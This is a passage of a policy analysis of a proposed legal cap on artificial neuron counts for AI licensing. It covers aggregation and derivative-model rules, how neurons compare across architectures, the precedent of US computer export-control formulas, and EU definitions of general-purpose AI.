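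In *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms*, the computer scientist Julian Togelius (2023) objected to size thresholds in general. Nobody knows what future AI methods will look like, he argued, and they may use many small models that communicate, perhaps across many computers. A threshold for single models would then miss the most capable systems. He was writing about parameters, but the same argument applies equally to neurons. Togelius concluded that effective regulation would require monitoring what people compute on their own devices, which he considered far worse than any risk from AI.

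Other areas of law deal with a similar problem through aggregation rules, which specify when to add separate things together. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and they must treat several smaller ones as a single transaction if they know the same person made them on the same day. Splitting up a payment to avoid the report is an offence. Under the US Clean Air Act, regulators add up the hazardous emissions of all the sources on one site that are under common control, so a factory cannot escape the rules for major polluters by treating each chimney as a separate plant.

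These precedents answer part of Togelius's objection. A law can cover a group of small models without covering everybody's computer, if it specifies what makes them a group. The precedents are less help in deciding whether the group's total number of neurons reflects what it can do. Two deposits of $6,000 are worth as much as one of $12,000, but two networks with 6 million neurons each, which exchange only text, probably can't do as much as one network with 12 million.

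A group of networks should probably count as one system only if one developer, or several acting together, arranged for the networks to pass outputs to one another to do a task. Common control alone is too broad a test, because it would add together every network that a large company owns, including its spam filters and translation software. Communication alone is broader still, because programs from thousands of unrelated firms exchange data over the internet all day.

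A company may split a job among a thousand copies of one model. Under a distinct-unit count, identical copies count once because they have the same weights. If the company trains each copy a little further on a different job, the weights differ and the count grows a thousandfold. This matches how the total count treats a mixture of experts, whose parts have the same design but different weights, though the increase may look harsh.

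Spreading a network over many computers doesn't change its neuron count, though it may make the network harder to find. Transformer dismisses the similar worry that decentralised training would let developers hide their computing, citing the cost of training a frontier model. That reply is weaker for a neuron cap, because a network with more than 10 million neurons isn't necessarily expensive to train. The cost depends on how many weights it has and how long the developer trains it.

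### Databases and tools

Togelius also suggested that future systems may keep their knowledge outside the network, in text, images, spreadsheets or ordinary databases. He pointed out that a typical desktop computer has more storage than the largest AI models need, and that nobody would ban large amounts of data.

Adding up the neurons in all of a system's parts does not account for a database, because a database has no neurons. Suppose one developer trains a network with 12 million neurons that has memorised a library of chemistry, and another trains one with 4 million that looks up the same library on a disk. The second system is exempt even if it answers every question as well as the first. If it uses another neural network to find the right pages, that network's neurons count, but the library does not. A neuron cap cannot close this gap, so it has to be left to some other rule.

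Tools such as calculators and web browsers have no neurons, so a model that uses one keeps the same count. Counting is harder when the tool is itself a large model. For example, a shop might write a short program that sends its customers' questions to a licensed model on another company's servers. If the law added the two together, every such shop would need a licence, even though the regulator has already examined the model. The law could avoid this by excluding from a system's count the neurons of any licensed system it merely sends requests to.

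### Models made from other models

Most developers now start from an existing model. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, attach small modules, remove parts, or use it to teach another model. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) argue that a sound threshold for training compute has to deal with fine-tuning, using one model to train another, adding neurons to a trained model, and using extra computation when the model answers a question.

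A neuron cap handles model expansion better than a compute threshold does. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that growing a trained model uses 20% to 76% less compute than training a large one from scratch, so a compute threshold has to be adjusted for expansion. A neuron cap needs no such adjustment because the added neurons count toward it. The cap works less well for fine-tuning and extra computation when the model is used, since both can make a model more capable without adding neurons.

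Small added modules make it hard to decide what counts as one system. Suppose a company adapts GPT-3 to legal work by attaching a module with 64 neurons to each of its 96 layers. The module has 6,144 neurons and cannot work without the base model's 4.7 million, so it makes little sense to count it alone. But if the base model is above the cap, the combined system is too, and everyone who adapts the model would need a licence. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Meta's language model Llama at the end of 2024.

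Regulators of compute have set thresholds to exclude such people. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act explains that someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and then has to document only the modification. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it uses more than 15% of the original training compute. They base this figure on a published formula for how a language model's prediction error falls as training compute grows. Under that formula, it takes 14.4% more compute, which they round up, to cut the error by 2%, about the smallest change that can be distinguished from random variation.

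A neuron count cannot distinguish light adaptation from retraining, because fine-tuning adds no neurons. A rule that exempted modifications adding less than 15% to the count would therefore exempt even the most extensive retraining. A statute would have to measure compute to separate the two.

California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 instead defined a "covered model derivative", which included an unmodified copy of a covered model, a copy with a limited amount of fine-tuning or other changes, and a copy combined with other software. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that these provisions applied only if the starting model was already over the threshold. An aggregation rule for neurons would also have to cover parts that are each below the cap but together exceed it.

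Pruning, the removal of neurons or connections from a trained network, can bring a network under the cap. A developer might train a network with 12 million neurons, find that 3 million of them hardly ever activate, and release the remaining 9 million. The draft rule applies to anyone who "trains or releases" a system over the cap, so the developer needs a licence for the training. Another firm that released the pruned version would not need one, even though the network is about as capable as before.

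The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define "model" broadly enough to include later versions. A model's life begins with its main training run, and anything the same provider does to it afterwards is part of the same model. A neuron cap could similarly assign every altered network the highest neuron count the original network had. This works well when the developer removes neurons that did nothing, but badly when someone cuts a large network down to a small part that can only sort invoices, because that part would still need a licence.

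Distillation, training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", is harder to classify. The student may contain none of the teacher's weights but can still acquire much of its ability. Pistillo and Villalobos cite TinyBERT, which is 7.5 times smaller than the BERT model it learned from. If neurons shrank in the same proportion, a teacher the size of DeepSeek-V3 could have a student with about 4 million hidden units. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend either regulating a student whenever its teacher is over the threshold or lowering the threshold for students by a factor of ten. That factor looks high for compute. They infer it partly from how much smaller students are, and in the one comparison they plot, the best students needed 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5.

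The European Commission treats teacher models more leniently and does not require a provider to count the compute used to train them. The provider must still count the compute used to generate training data that is not public, including data it discarded. If a model wrote 100 samples and the provider kept ten, the compute for all 100 counts. When a provider merges the weights of several models, the compute used to train each one counts.

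### Counting a model's ancestors

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a much stricter rule for compute. It would limit "compute graph size", roughly the number of arithmetic operations that lead to a trained model. Above a Frontier threshold, government or international inspectors would have to monitor the training run live and could pause it. Above a higher Horizon threshold, training would be forbidden unless a supermajority of an expert board and every party to the agreement consented. Both thresholds would rise slightly every day on a fixed schedule, and the experts could vote to lower them if someone discovered a more efficient method.

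Under Dalrymple's rule, the count covers everything in a model's causal history back to September 2021, including the models it was fine-tuned from, the models that wrote some of its training data, and the ancestors of those models. Suppose a developer trains model X with 9 × 10^24 operations, fine-tunes it into Y with 2 × 10^24, and fine-tunes Y into Z with 10^24. No single run reaches the European threshold of 10^25, but Z's size under the rule is 1.2 × 10^25.

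Tracing every ancestor could take a long time, so the proposal includes a safe harbour. Developers can stop tracing once they show that every input to the run was either random numbers or data that provably existed before September 2021. For example, training a new network on an archive from 2020 would qualify.

Dalrymple would also adjust for number format, meaning how many bits are used to store each weight. Operations on longer numbers are more precise. His example coefficients count a multiplication as 0.7 of a standard operation in a 4-bit format, 1.0 in 8-bit, 1.2 in 16-bit, 1.3 in 32-bit and 1.33 in 64-bit. He describes them as negotiable and suggests basing them on experiments in which training runs differ only in number format. The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever the format. A neuron count avoids the issue, because changing the number format doesn't change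 the number of neurons.

The ancestry rule is harder to apply to neurons. Each training run uses new computation, so adding up the runs makes sense, but a fine-tuned network mostly has the same neurons as its parent. If X, Y and Z were GPT-3 and two successive fine-tuned versions of it, adding their neurons would give 14.2 million and put Z over the cap, although the network had not grown. Counting teacher models would also inflate the sum. To make the final V4 models, DeepSeek trained specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, then trained a single model to imitate them. If four specialists had the same design as V4-Pro, adding them to the final model would give 361 million hidden units, five times the number in the final model alone.

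Using the neuron count of a system's largest ancestor makes more sense than adding up the counts of all its ancestors. GPT-3's descendants then keep its count of 4.7 million, and a pruned network keeps the count it had before pruning.

Even so, an ancestry rule that counts the models that wrote a system's training data would cover almost everyone. Large models have written a good deal of the text now on the web, so a small model trained on recent web pages has large ancestors whether its developer knows it or not. The safe harbour is little use to someone building a spam filter who needs this year's spam. The European Commission leaves out synthetic data that anyone can access, because a developer may not be able to tell it from other public data, and a neuron cap would need the same exception.

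Counting ancestors would also remove an advantage of a neuron cap, which is that an inspector can check it using only the finished model. An inspector can't reliably tell from the weights which network was the model's teacher or how many neurons someone deleted. The inspector would need training logs to apply an ancestry rule, just as under a compute threshold.

### A draft aggregation rule

A clause that follows these choices could read:

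Networks count as one system if a developer, or several developers acting together, set them up to pass outputs to one another while doing a task, even if they run in different places. Identical copies count once. A system made by altering a trained network counts as having at least as many artificial neurons as that network had at its largest. The same rule applies to a system trained mainly on the non-public outputs of a larger network. If a system only sends requests to a separate licensed system, the licensed system's neurons are not added to the first system's count.

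A company would need a licence if it set up three language models, each with GPT-3's design but different weights, to plan, write and check software together. Each model has 4.7 million neurons and would be exempt alone, but together they have 14.2 million. The clause catches few narrow systems by accident, at least in image recognition. A car with 20 separate networks the size of VGG-16 would have about 250,000 neurons, and it would take 806 such networks to exceed the cap.

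The draft rule is harder to apply when nobody sells the group as a product. Someone who downloads three exempt models and connects them at home neither trains nor releases a system, so the rule doesn't apply. But if that person publishes the short program that connects them, a regulator could call it the release of a system with 14.2 million neurons, even though the program itself has none. Exempting such programs would leave open the most obvious way to build a large group of models, but licensing them would bring the regulator much closer to the personal computing that Togelius wanted to protect.

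Distillation is a harder case for the draft definition. If a language model with 4 million neurons is trained mainly on unpublished outputs of DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3's 61.2 million neurons count towards its total, and it needs a licence. The clause is meant to cover such models, but it also covers a spam filter with 400 neurons if its developer used DeepSeek-V3 to label the training emails.

The law could limit the clause to students that learn a wide range of tasks, but a regulator would then have to judge how general each student is, which counting neurons was meant to avoid. A minimum size would be simpler. If the clause applied only to students with more than 1 million neurons, it would cover the language model but not the spam filter, and an inspector could confirm the spam filter's exemption by counting its neurons. For any student above that limit, the inspector would still have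 to find out which system was the teacher.

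## Comparing different architectures under one rule

The draft aggregation rule adds up neurons across several networks. This makes sense only if neurons in different designs are roughly equivalent, which is the third premise of the case for a neuron cap. But a neuron in a large language model can account for tens of thousands of parameters, while one on a brain-like chip may have about a hundred, and some kinds of AI have no neurons.

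### Neurons and parameters in a transformer

Take a standard transformer with L layers, each d numbers wide. The feed-forward part of a layer usually has 4d hidden units, so the number of neurons, n, is

n = 4Ld.

As in GPT-3, each layer has four d × d tables of weights for attention and two d × 4d tables for the feed-forward part, or 12d² weights in all. Leaving out embeddings and biases, the number of parameters, N, is

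N = 12Ld².

Dividing N by n gives 3d parameters per neuron, so

N = 3nd.

In a transformer of width d, each hidden unit has d incoming weights and d outgoing weights, and its share of the attention weights is another d, for a total of 3d parameters per neuron. GPT-3 is 12,288 wide, so it has 36,864 parameters per neuron. GPT-2 XL is 1,600 wide and has 4,800.

Suppose a developer builds a transformer 16,384 wide. With a cap of 10 million neurons it can have 152 layers without a licence, which gives it 9.96 million neurons and about 490 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as GPT-3. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two when the network reads the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. A rule of thumb from 2022, based on experiments at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter, or 9.8 trillion tokens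 for this network. The total is

6 × 490 billion × 9.8 trillion ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP,

about three times the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

Developers now often use far more data per parameter, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a one-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion tokens, or 1,000 tokens per parameter. Even 100 tokens per parameter would raise the training compute of the 490-billion-parameter network to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and the network would still be exempt.

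The number of parameters that fit under the cap depends on the width:

| Width | Most layers allowed | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 610 | 123 billion |
| 8,192 | 305 | 246 billion |
| 16,384 | 152 | 490 billion |
| 32,768 | 76 | 979 billion |
| 65,536 | 38 | 1.96 trillion |

A developer can also reduce the number of neurons without reducing the number of parameters. GPT-3 has 96 layers and 4.7 million neurons. With 24 layers, each twice as wide, it would have about the same number of parameters but only 2.4 million neurons.

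The figure of 3d parameters per neuron holds only when a layer has the usual four hidden units per unit of width. With r hidden units per unit of width, each neuron accounts for (2 + 4/r)d parameters. Reducing r from 4 to 1 doubles this to 6d, so twice as many parameters fit under the cap at the same width. Shazeer's gated layers have fewer parameters per neuron, 2.25d, because the draft definition counts both sums in a gated pair.

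### What it costs to change a network's shape

A neuron cap therefore rewards developers for building wide, shallow networks. If such networks were much worse than deep ones of the same size, few developers would want to build them, and this would matter less. Several research groups have compared networks of different shapes, with conflicting results.

*Index SLM Technical Report* summarises two earlier findings. Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that performance depends mainly on the number of parameters and only weakly on shape. Tay and colleagues reported in 2022 that deeper, narrower models do better when developers adapt them to new tasks. The Index team then trained two models with 1.01 billion parameters each, not counting embeddings. The model with 36 layers consistently did better than the one with 9 wider layers. If both had the usual proportions, the shallow model was twice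 as wide as the deeper one and had half as many neurons. The team did not establish the depth at which adding layers stops helping.

Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, found the opposite in larger models. They trained 30 transformers with between 17 million and 7 billion parameters. Near the top of that range, a network with 64 layers and 6.38 billion parameters did worse than one with 32 layers and 6.86 billion. The deeper network's prediction error was 0.12 nats higher, which means that it gave the correct next token about 11% less probability on average. Having 7% fewer parameters would normally make a much smaller difference. With the usual proportions, the better network would have had about a quarter fewer neurons than the deeper one.

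Fahim and Karim also estimated how the best shape changes with training compute, C. The best width grows in proportion to C^0.34 and the best depth to C^0.12, so the number of neurons, which is proportional to width times depth, grows as C^0.46. With 100 times the compute, the best network would be 4.8 times as wide and 1.7 times as deep. It would have 40 times as many parameters but only about 8 times as many neurons. These exponents are probably rough, since under the 20-token rule 100 times the compute means only 10 times the parameters. But if the trend is in the right direction, developers who follow the best design will use fewer neurons per parameter as their models grow.

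One possible reason is that extra layers bring diminishing returns. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) suggests that width limits what a network can represent, while depth limits how well it can transform those representations. It links the effect of depth to the similarity of most layers. If the error due to limited depth is inversely proportional to the number of layers, going from 50 layers to 100 only halves that error.

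According to *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025), developers commonly increase width and depth together in a fixed ratio, but existing theory cannot show that this is the best use of compute. A network with GPT-3's width-to-depth ratio of 128 would reach 10 million neurons at about 537 billion parameters.

Experiments on shape are also hard to interpret. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that changing a network's depth and width can alter how well training works and where the network has bottlenecks. It recommends that comparisons separately report the number of stored parameters, the amount of training and the compute needed to run the model.

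Developers also have a practical reason to prefer wide networks. *Index SLM Technical Report* notes that the memory needed for a network's intermediate results grows with L × d, while its parameters and arithmetic grow with L × d². The neuron count is four times L × d, so it is a fair guide to how much working memory a transformer needs during training, but a poor guide to how much it can store in its weights.

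A developer close to the cap could probably switch to a wider network with little loss of performance. The Index result suggests some loss at one billion parameters, and Fahim and Karim's suggests a gain at seven billion. Neither group tested networks with hundreds of billions of parameters, the size at which a cap of 10 million neurons would apply.

### Designs with different parts

The count means something different in other designs. State-space models, an alternative to transformers, read text one token at a time and keep a running summary called the state. At each token, the model shrinks the old state, adds new information and reads out a weighted sum. It applies no non-linear function to the state, so the numbers in the state are not neurons under the draft definition.

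The best-known example is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023. A version with 2.8 billion parameters has 64 layers, each 2,560 wide. Each layer has 5,120 channels, and each channel has three components that fit the definition: one that processes the input, one that controls the output and one that sets how fast the state changes. The total is at least 983,040 neurons. A transformer with the same width and about the same number of parameters has 32 layers and 327,680 neurons. A developer who chose Mamba would reach the cap with about a third as many parameters. The count leaves out the state, which holds 16 numbers per channel, or 5.2 million across all the layers.

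Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which Ziming Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, put the non-linear functions on the connections. Each connection applies its own curve, learned in training, and each unit only adds up the results. Two layers of 100 units each have 10,000 of these curves between them. An inspector could count the 100 units in a layer as neurons, or the 10,000 curves, or could count nothing because no unit applies its own function to its sum.

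With this design, a developer can make the one-variable functions more complex instead of adding units, and a neuron count would miss the change. The design is based on Andrey Kolmogorov's 1957 proof that any continuous function of several variables can be built from additions and functions of one variable. For an image of 784 pixels, 1,569 intermediate sums are enough, however complicated the function. But the one-variable functions required can be far too irregular for a network to learn, so nobody could build a general-purpose system this way from 1,569 units.

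Decision trees have no neurons, so they would be exempt whatever their size. A tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a borrower has ever missed a payment, and banks use large collections of trees to score loans. The exemption does little harm while trees do mostly narrow jobs, but it depends on how the program is written. A programmer can rewrite a tree as a neural network by using one neuron for each question and one for each possible outcome. A tree with 1,000 questions becomes a network with 2,001 neurons, and 5,000 such trees have just over 10 million. The bank would need a licence for the rewritten version, even though it would give each borrower the same score as the original trees.

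Conversely, a tree can exactly represent a network that uses only ReLU functions, because such a network amounts to a set of linear formulas with conditions that determine which one applies. For a large network, the tree would be far too big to store, so this conversion isn't a practical way around the cap.

### Neuromorphic machines

The spiking networks that run on neuromorphic chips can have very large neuron counts. Two of the largest machines built to run such networks are Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, and Darwin Monkey, which Zhejiang University in China unveiled in 2025:

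| | Neurons | Connections | Connections per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | about 110 |
| Darwin Monkey | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 50 |
| GPT-3 | 4.7 million | 175 billion parameters | about 37,000 |

Hala Point can hold about 240 times as many neurons as GPT-3 has, but fewer connections than GPT-3 has parameters. A network that filled it would have 115 times as many neurons as the cap allows.

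The figures for the two machines are capacities. If a researcher uses Hala Point to run a 1,000-neuron network that recognises hand gestures, the trained system has 1,000 neurons and should be exempt. But a spiking network with 20 million neurons and 100 connections per neuron would need a licence, even though its 2 billion connections are not many more than the parameters in GPT-2 XL.

One advantage of counting neurons in neuromorphic chips is that the number usually stays the same while the weights change. Kashif and colleagues explain that many of these chips keep learning while in use, so there is no final set of weights for an inspector to examine.

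Neither of the two measures that Kashif and colleagues propose, energy use and the rate at which a chip's connections change, would put different designs on one scale. Intel's Loihi 2, the chip in Hala Point, uses about 0.0025 millijoules to classify a handwritten digit, while graphics processors of similar accuracy use 10 to 30. That is 4,000 to 12,000 times as much energy for the same job, so energy use is a poor guide to what a system can do. A regulator could use the rate of change to restrict a system that suddenly starts to learn quickly, but that rate doesn't measure the system's size.

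Kashif and colleagues also recommend that governments classify architectures by how easy they are to govern, for example by whether their weights are fixed, and adapt the rules to each class. Governments have tried something like this with computers.

### How export controls compare computers

Since the early 1990s, the United States and its allies have restricted exports of powerful computers, and to do so they needed a single measure for machines of very different designs. Until 2006 they used composite theoretical performance (CTP), a formula that gave a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, cautioned that a higher CTP meant greater theoretical speed but not necessarily better performance on a given task.

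By 2000 the formula was out of date. Government and industry experts told GAO auditors that the figure depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and left out how quickly data moved between the processor's parts (*Export Controls*, 2000). An expert group had already found that real machines' performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two.

A committee that advised the Commerce Department considered replacing the formula with a count of processors, so that a computer with eight or more, for instance, might need a licence. This is the closest precedent for a neuron cap, and it had similar attractions. It was simpler than the formula, and officials thought the limit would not have to change whenever processors got faster. But committee members told GAO that the count was no better a guide to performance than MTOPS. They also said that specialists disagreed on what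 a processor was, and that very fast single processors and unusual designs would need exceptions.

The US government eventually rejected the idea. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that all the alternatives suggested since 1999 "raised definitional problems" or required even more confidential data from manufacturers. It also explains that the old formula, CTP, overstated the scientific performance of cheap chips by as much as a factor of two, because it gave credit for the calculations with short numbers that these chips could by then do for sound and video. CTP also arguably understated the performance of vector supercomputers, which process whole lists of numbers at once and mattered most for national security.

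The replacement, adjusted peak performance (APP), gives different designs different weights. For each processor, the exporter works out R, the highest possible number of 64-bit additions and multiplications per second, in trillions. The exporter multiplies R by 0.9 for a vector processor or 0.3 for any other kind, then adds up the results:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), and the first limit was 0.75 WT. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) works through real machines. An ordinary AMD Opteron processor ran at 2.6 billion cycles per second and did two operations per cycle, which gives

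0.3 × 2.6 × 2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00156 WT.

A vector processor in the Cray X1E ran at 1.13 billion cycles per second and did 16 operations per cycle:

0.9 × 1.13 × 16 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0163 WT.

The Cray processor was about 3.5 times as fast as the Opteron in raw speed, but its rating was more than ten times as high. It took 47 Cray processors or 481 Opterons to exceed the limit.

Officials based the two weights on the share of theoretical speed they had observed machines reach on applications that mattered to them, and the Bureau of Industry and Security called 0.3 a "rough approximation". The rule also defined a vector processor. Among other things, the processor must have at least eight vector registers (small stores for lists of numbers) that can each hold at least 64 numbers. A processor whose registers held only 63 would get the lower weight, and so a third of the rating it would get as a vector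 processor.

APP still left gaps. It gives a rating of zero to any processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic, however fast, and much of the arithmetic in AI training now uses numbers with fewer bits. The formula also did not fit some unusual machines easily. For chips that users can reconfigure, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected ratings to be based on the manufacturer's experience, possibly with confidential data.

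Clusters were a larger gap. GAO had called the whole system ineffective in 2000 because buyers could link uncontrolled computers into clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for countries such as China and Russia was 28,000. APP did not solve this, because under the Bureau of Industry and Security's guide, a cluster of four-processor Opteron servers on an ordinary network is rated at 0.00624 WT whether it has two servers or a thousand. A machine with 4,096 Opterons of the same speed, connected by Cray's own network, is rated at 6.39 WT.

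The limits had to rise again and again:

| Year | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 MTOPS | 2,000 MTOPS |
| 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | 28,000 MTOPS |
| 2002 | 85,000 MTOPS | 190,000 MTOPS |
| 2006 | new formula | 0.75 WT |
| 2014 | 3 WT | 8 WT |
| 2017 | 12.5 WT | 16 WT |
| 2023 | 29 WT | 70 WT |

The 1996 figures covered most exports. The 2000 and 2002 figures applied to countries such as China and Russia, and the 20,000 MTOPS limit applied only to civilian buyers in those countries. Under APP alone, the limit rose 93-fold in 17 years.

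Most of these increases followed the computing power available on the market. In 2000 the government expected computers with 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so it set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000. The law required the president to report on every military use of computers up to the new limit, but GAO found that the report covered only 22 of 172 known uses. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) again called for more thorough analysis when the limit rose from 85,000 to 190,000.

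Regulators made later increases for similar reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2014) cites rapid progress in chips with several processors. WorldECR (2017), a trade journal on export controls, reported the rise to 16 WT. In 2023 large commercial servers were about to cross the limit, and demand for them was growing in banking and healthcare. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023), the new limit of 70 WT would allow a few years' growth before the next adjustment.

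### Three ways to compare neuron counts

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's guide, an export rating should be easy to work out, independent of software, open to government audit, and a single number for each machine. A neuron count nearly meets these requirements, but it treats all designs alike. Any adjustment for design must keep the count about as easy to check.

The nearest equivalent of APP is a conversion factor for each architecture. If a standard transformer has a factor of 1, Mamba's could be one third, because it has about three times as many neurons as a transformer of the same width and parameter count. The Mamba model with 983,040 neurons would then count as having 327,680. An inspector could apply a table of these factors in minutes.

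Multiplying neuron counts by one fixed factor per design would not account for differences in width. GPT-3 and GPT-2 XL are both standard transformers and would have the same factor, although GPT-3 has 7.7 times as many parameters per neuron. The factor would have to depend on width as well. Developers would also argue over how to classify mixed designs, as with the definition of a vector processor, and a new design would have no factor until the regulator set one. Decision trees would remain exempt under any factor because they have no neurons.

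A regulator could instead set the factors by testing which sizes of different designs perform equally well. Suppose a transformer with 1 million neurons and a state-space model with 2 million predict text equally well after the same amount of training. Each neuron in the state-space model would then count as half a transformer neuron. This method relates more directly to the purpose of a cap than counting parts does, and it could also cover decision trees.

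The result would depend on the test and on how well each side trained its model. State-space models tend to be worse than transformers at copying exact passages from earlier in a text, so a test of copying would produce a different factor from a test of general prediction. Even for transformers alone, the Index team and Fahim and Karim reached opposite conclusions about depth.

Some computer industry representatives raised similar objections to a standard speed test. They told GAO that companies would never agree on a test, and that designers could get around the intent of any test officials chose. The same machine could also get different results on Linpack, a leading test, with a different operating system.

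Neuromorphic researchers have made some progress on common tests. Kashif and colleagues describe how makers of neuromorphic chips used to report results in different units and choose tasks that suited their own hardware. NeuroBench, a project by a group of companies and universities, now provides shared tasks and measures. But its tasks include recognising handwritten digits and gestures, and two systems equally good at those may differ greatly in generality. A neuron cap was meant to avoid the difficulties of measuring capabilities, and a broader test would bring them back.

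The remaining option is to convert every design into a common unit, such as parameters or bits. Transformers, state-space models and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks all consist largely of numbers learned during training. Spiking networks have learned connection weights, and decision trees have a cut-off value at each split. An inspector can count all of these without deciding what a neuron is.

A count in bits also reflects how precisely a system stores its numbers, so developers could easily get under a limit by storing them less precisely. GPT-3's parameters take up 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each and 700 billion at 4 bits each. Developers can often make that change with little loss of performance, so a limit in bits would mostly reward compression. Dalrymple's coefficients for number formats reduce a similar effect for arithmetic, but a regulator would have to agree on them and keep them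 up to date. Counting parameters avoids the problem, but it treats coarse and precise numbers as equal. A parameter may also contribute more to performance in one design than in another.

The regulator would still have to convert the 10 million neurons into the new unit. The Bureau of Industry and Security faced the same task when it replaced CTP. To convert some of its old limits, it found a chip whose CTP rating matched the limit, calculated that chip's APP and rounded up. A limit of 6 MTOPS, for example, roughly matched the rating of Intel's 386 processor and became 0.00001 WT. With neurons, the result depends heavily on the reference model. Ten million neurons correspond to 48 billion parameters at GPT-2 XL's width, 369 billion at GPT-3's and 490 billion at a width of 16,384.

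If a law had to keep the neuron as its unit, it could choose GPT-3 as the reference and add this clause:

> A system counts as having one artificial neuron for every 36,864 parameters set in training.

The clause removes the advantage of wide networks. The network with 490 billion parameters would count as having 13.3 million neurons and would need a licence, whatever its shape. GPT-3 would stay at about 4.7 million, and a spiking network that filled Hala Point, with its 128 billion connections, would fall from 1.15 billion neurons to about 3.5 million. But because inspectors applying the clause would not need to count neurons, the same law could require a licence above 369 billion parameters, which developers and regulators could check without the division.

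## What "general-purpose" and "narrow" mean in law

A neuron cap is meant to require licenses for general-purpose AI and exempt narrow AI. Counting parameters or converted neurons measures only a system's size, so checking whether the cap does this requires a separate way to tell the two apart. The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed definition now in force, which depends mainly on what a model can do.

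### The European definition

Under Article 3(63) of the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Other developers must also be able to build it into various systems or applications. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) recount how legislators arrived at this wording in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 defined foundation models, meaning large models that others adapt, separately from general-purpose AI systems. Negotiators kept only the general-purpose category after a final session of 36 hours. Gstrein and his co-authors suggest that legislators may have chosen such general wording because it was flexible.

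The definition has several parts, and each leaves something open.

The definition of a general-purpose AI model covers only the model, which is one component of a finished product. A separate definition covers general-purpose AI systems, which are built on these models. For example, the network that writes a chatbot's answers is a model, and the chatbot that people use is a system. The draft neuron cap applies to the total number of neurons in all of a system's networks.

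The Act gives no number for "a wide range" and no method for deciding when two tasks are distinct. Translating from French into German and from German into French could count as one task or two. "Competently" is just as vague. In a 2026 guide to legal definitions from Aspen Digital, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues note that the European Commission's guidelines on the Act never explain the word. They also question its implication that only competent models need regulation, since incompetence is often a reason to regulate people.

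The Act's definition covers models "including where" developers train them by self-supervision on a large amount of data, so models trained in other ways can also qualify. In self-supervised training, a model learns by predicting hidden parts of its data, such as the next word of a text, so nobody has to label the right answers.

The definition applies however a company puts the model on the market, whether as a download or through a paid online service. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The draft neuron cap has no such exception, and its licence requirement begins with training. This difference matters if a model could be dangerous while it is still in the laboratory.

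Since August 2025, a company whose model meets the definition has had to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It doesn't need a licence, so a mistaken classification has less serious consequences for a company under the Act than it would under a neuron cap.

### Task-specific models

The Act doesn't define narrow AI. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) calls it task-specific AI and defines it by how developers build it. The developers start with a task, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan, and collect past cases with known outcomes. They then train a model to reproduce those outcomes, hoping it will also predict new cases correctly.

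Wang and colleagues describe a general-purpose model as one that learns by self-supervision and has no specific task beyond the prediction that this requires. To predict missing words in any sort of text, a language model has to form an internal representation of words, which it can then use for tasks nobody trained it to do. Wang and colleagues say that such models usually have billions of parameters but don't have to. They regard size and the transformer design as consequences of the training method or as current engineering habits.

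This account is clearer than the Act's on some points, since an inspector with the training records can see whether there was a labelled task. But some models are hard to classify under it. BERT learned by self-supervision but does not write fluent text, and some developers use self-supervision for a single purpose. Wang and colleagues also count a general-purpose model as such after someone has fine-tuned it to make one kind of prediction, so a hospital that adapts a large language model only to sort referral letters would still have a general-purpose model.

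### Degrees of generality

A model can be general in at least three ways. It may perform many tasks without modification, other people may be able to adapt it easily to new tasks, or it may serve many kinds of user. A model that is general in one of these ways may not be general in the others.

VGG-16, for instance, only sorts photographs. But Gstrein and colleagues list the VGG design among those that developers have widely adapted to other work by adjusting a trained network's parameters instead of training a new one. VGG-16 is therefore fairly general if adaptability counts, even though it performs only one task. A translation service is also narrow when measured by number of tasks, but tourists, judges and engineers all use it.

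Even a single-task model may handle less of its task than its name implies. Gstrein and colleagues cite a model that detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre but did significantly worse on similar scans from another.

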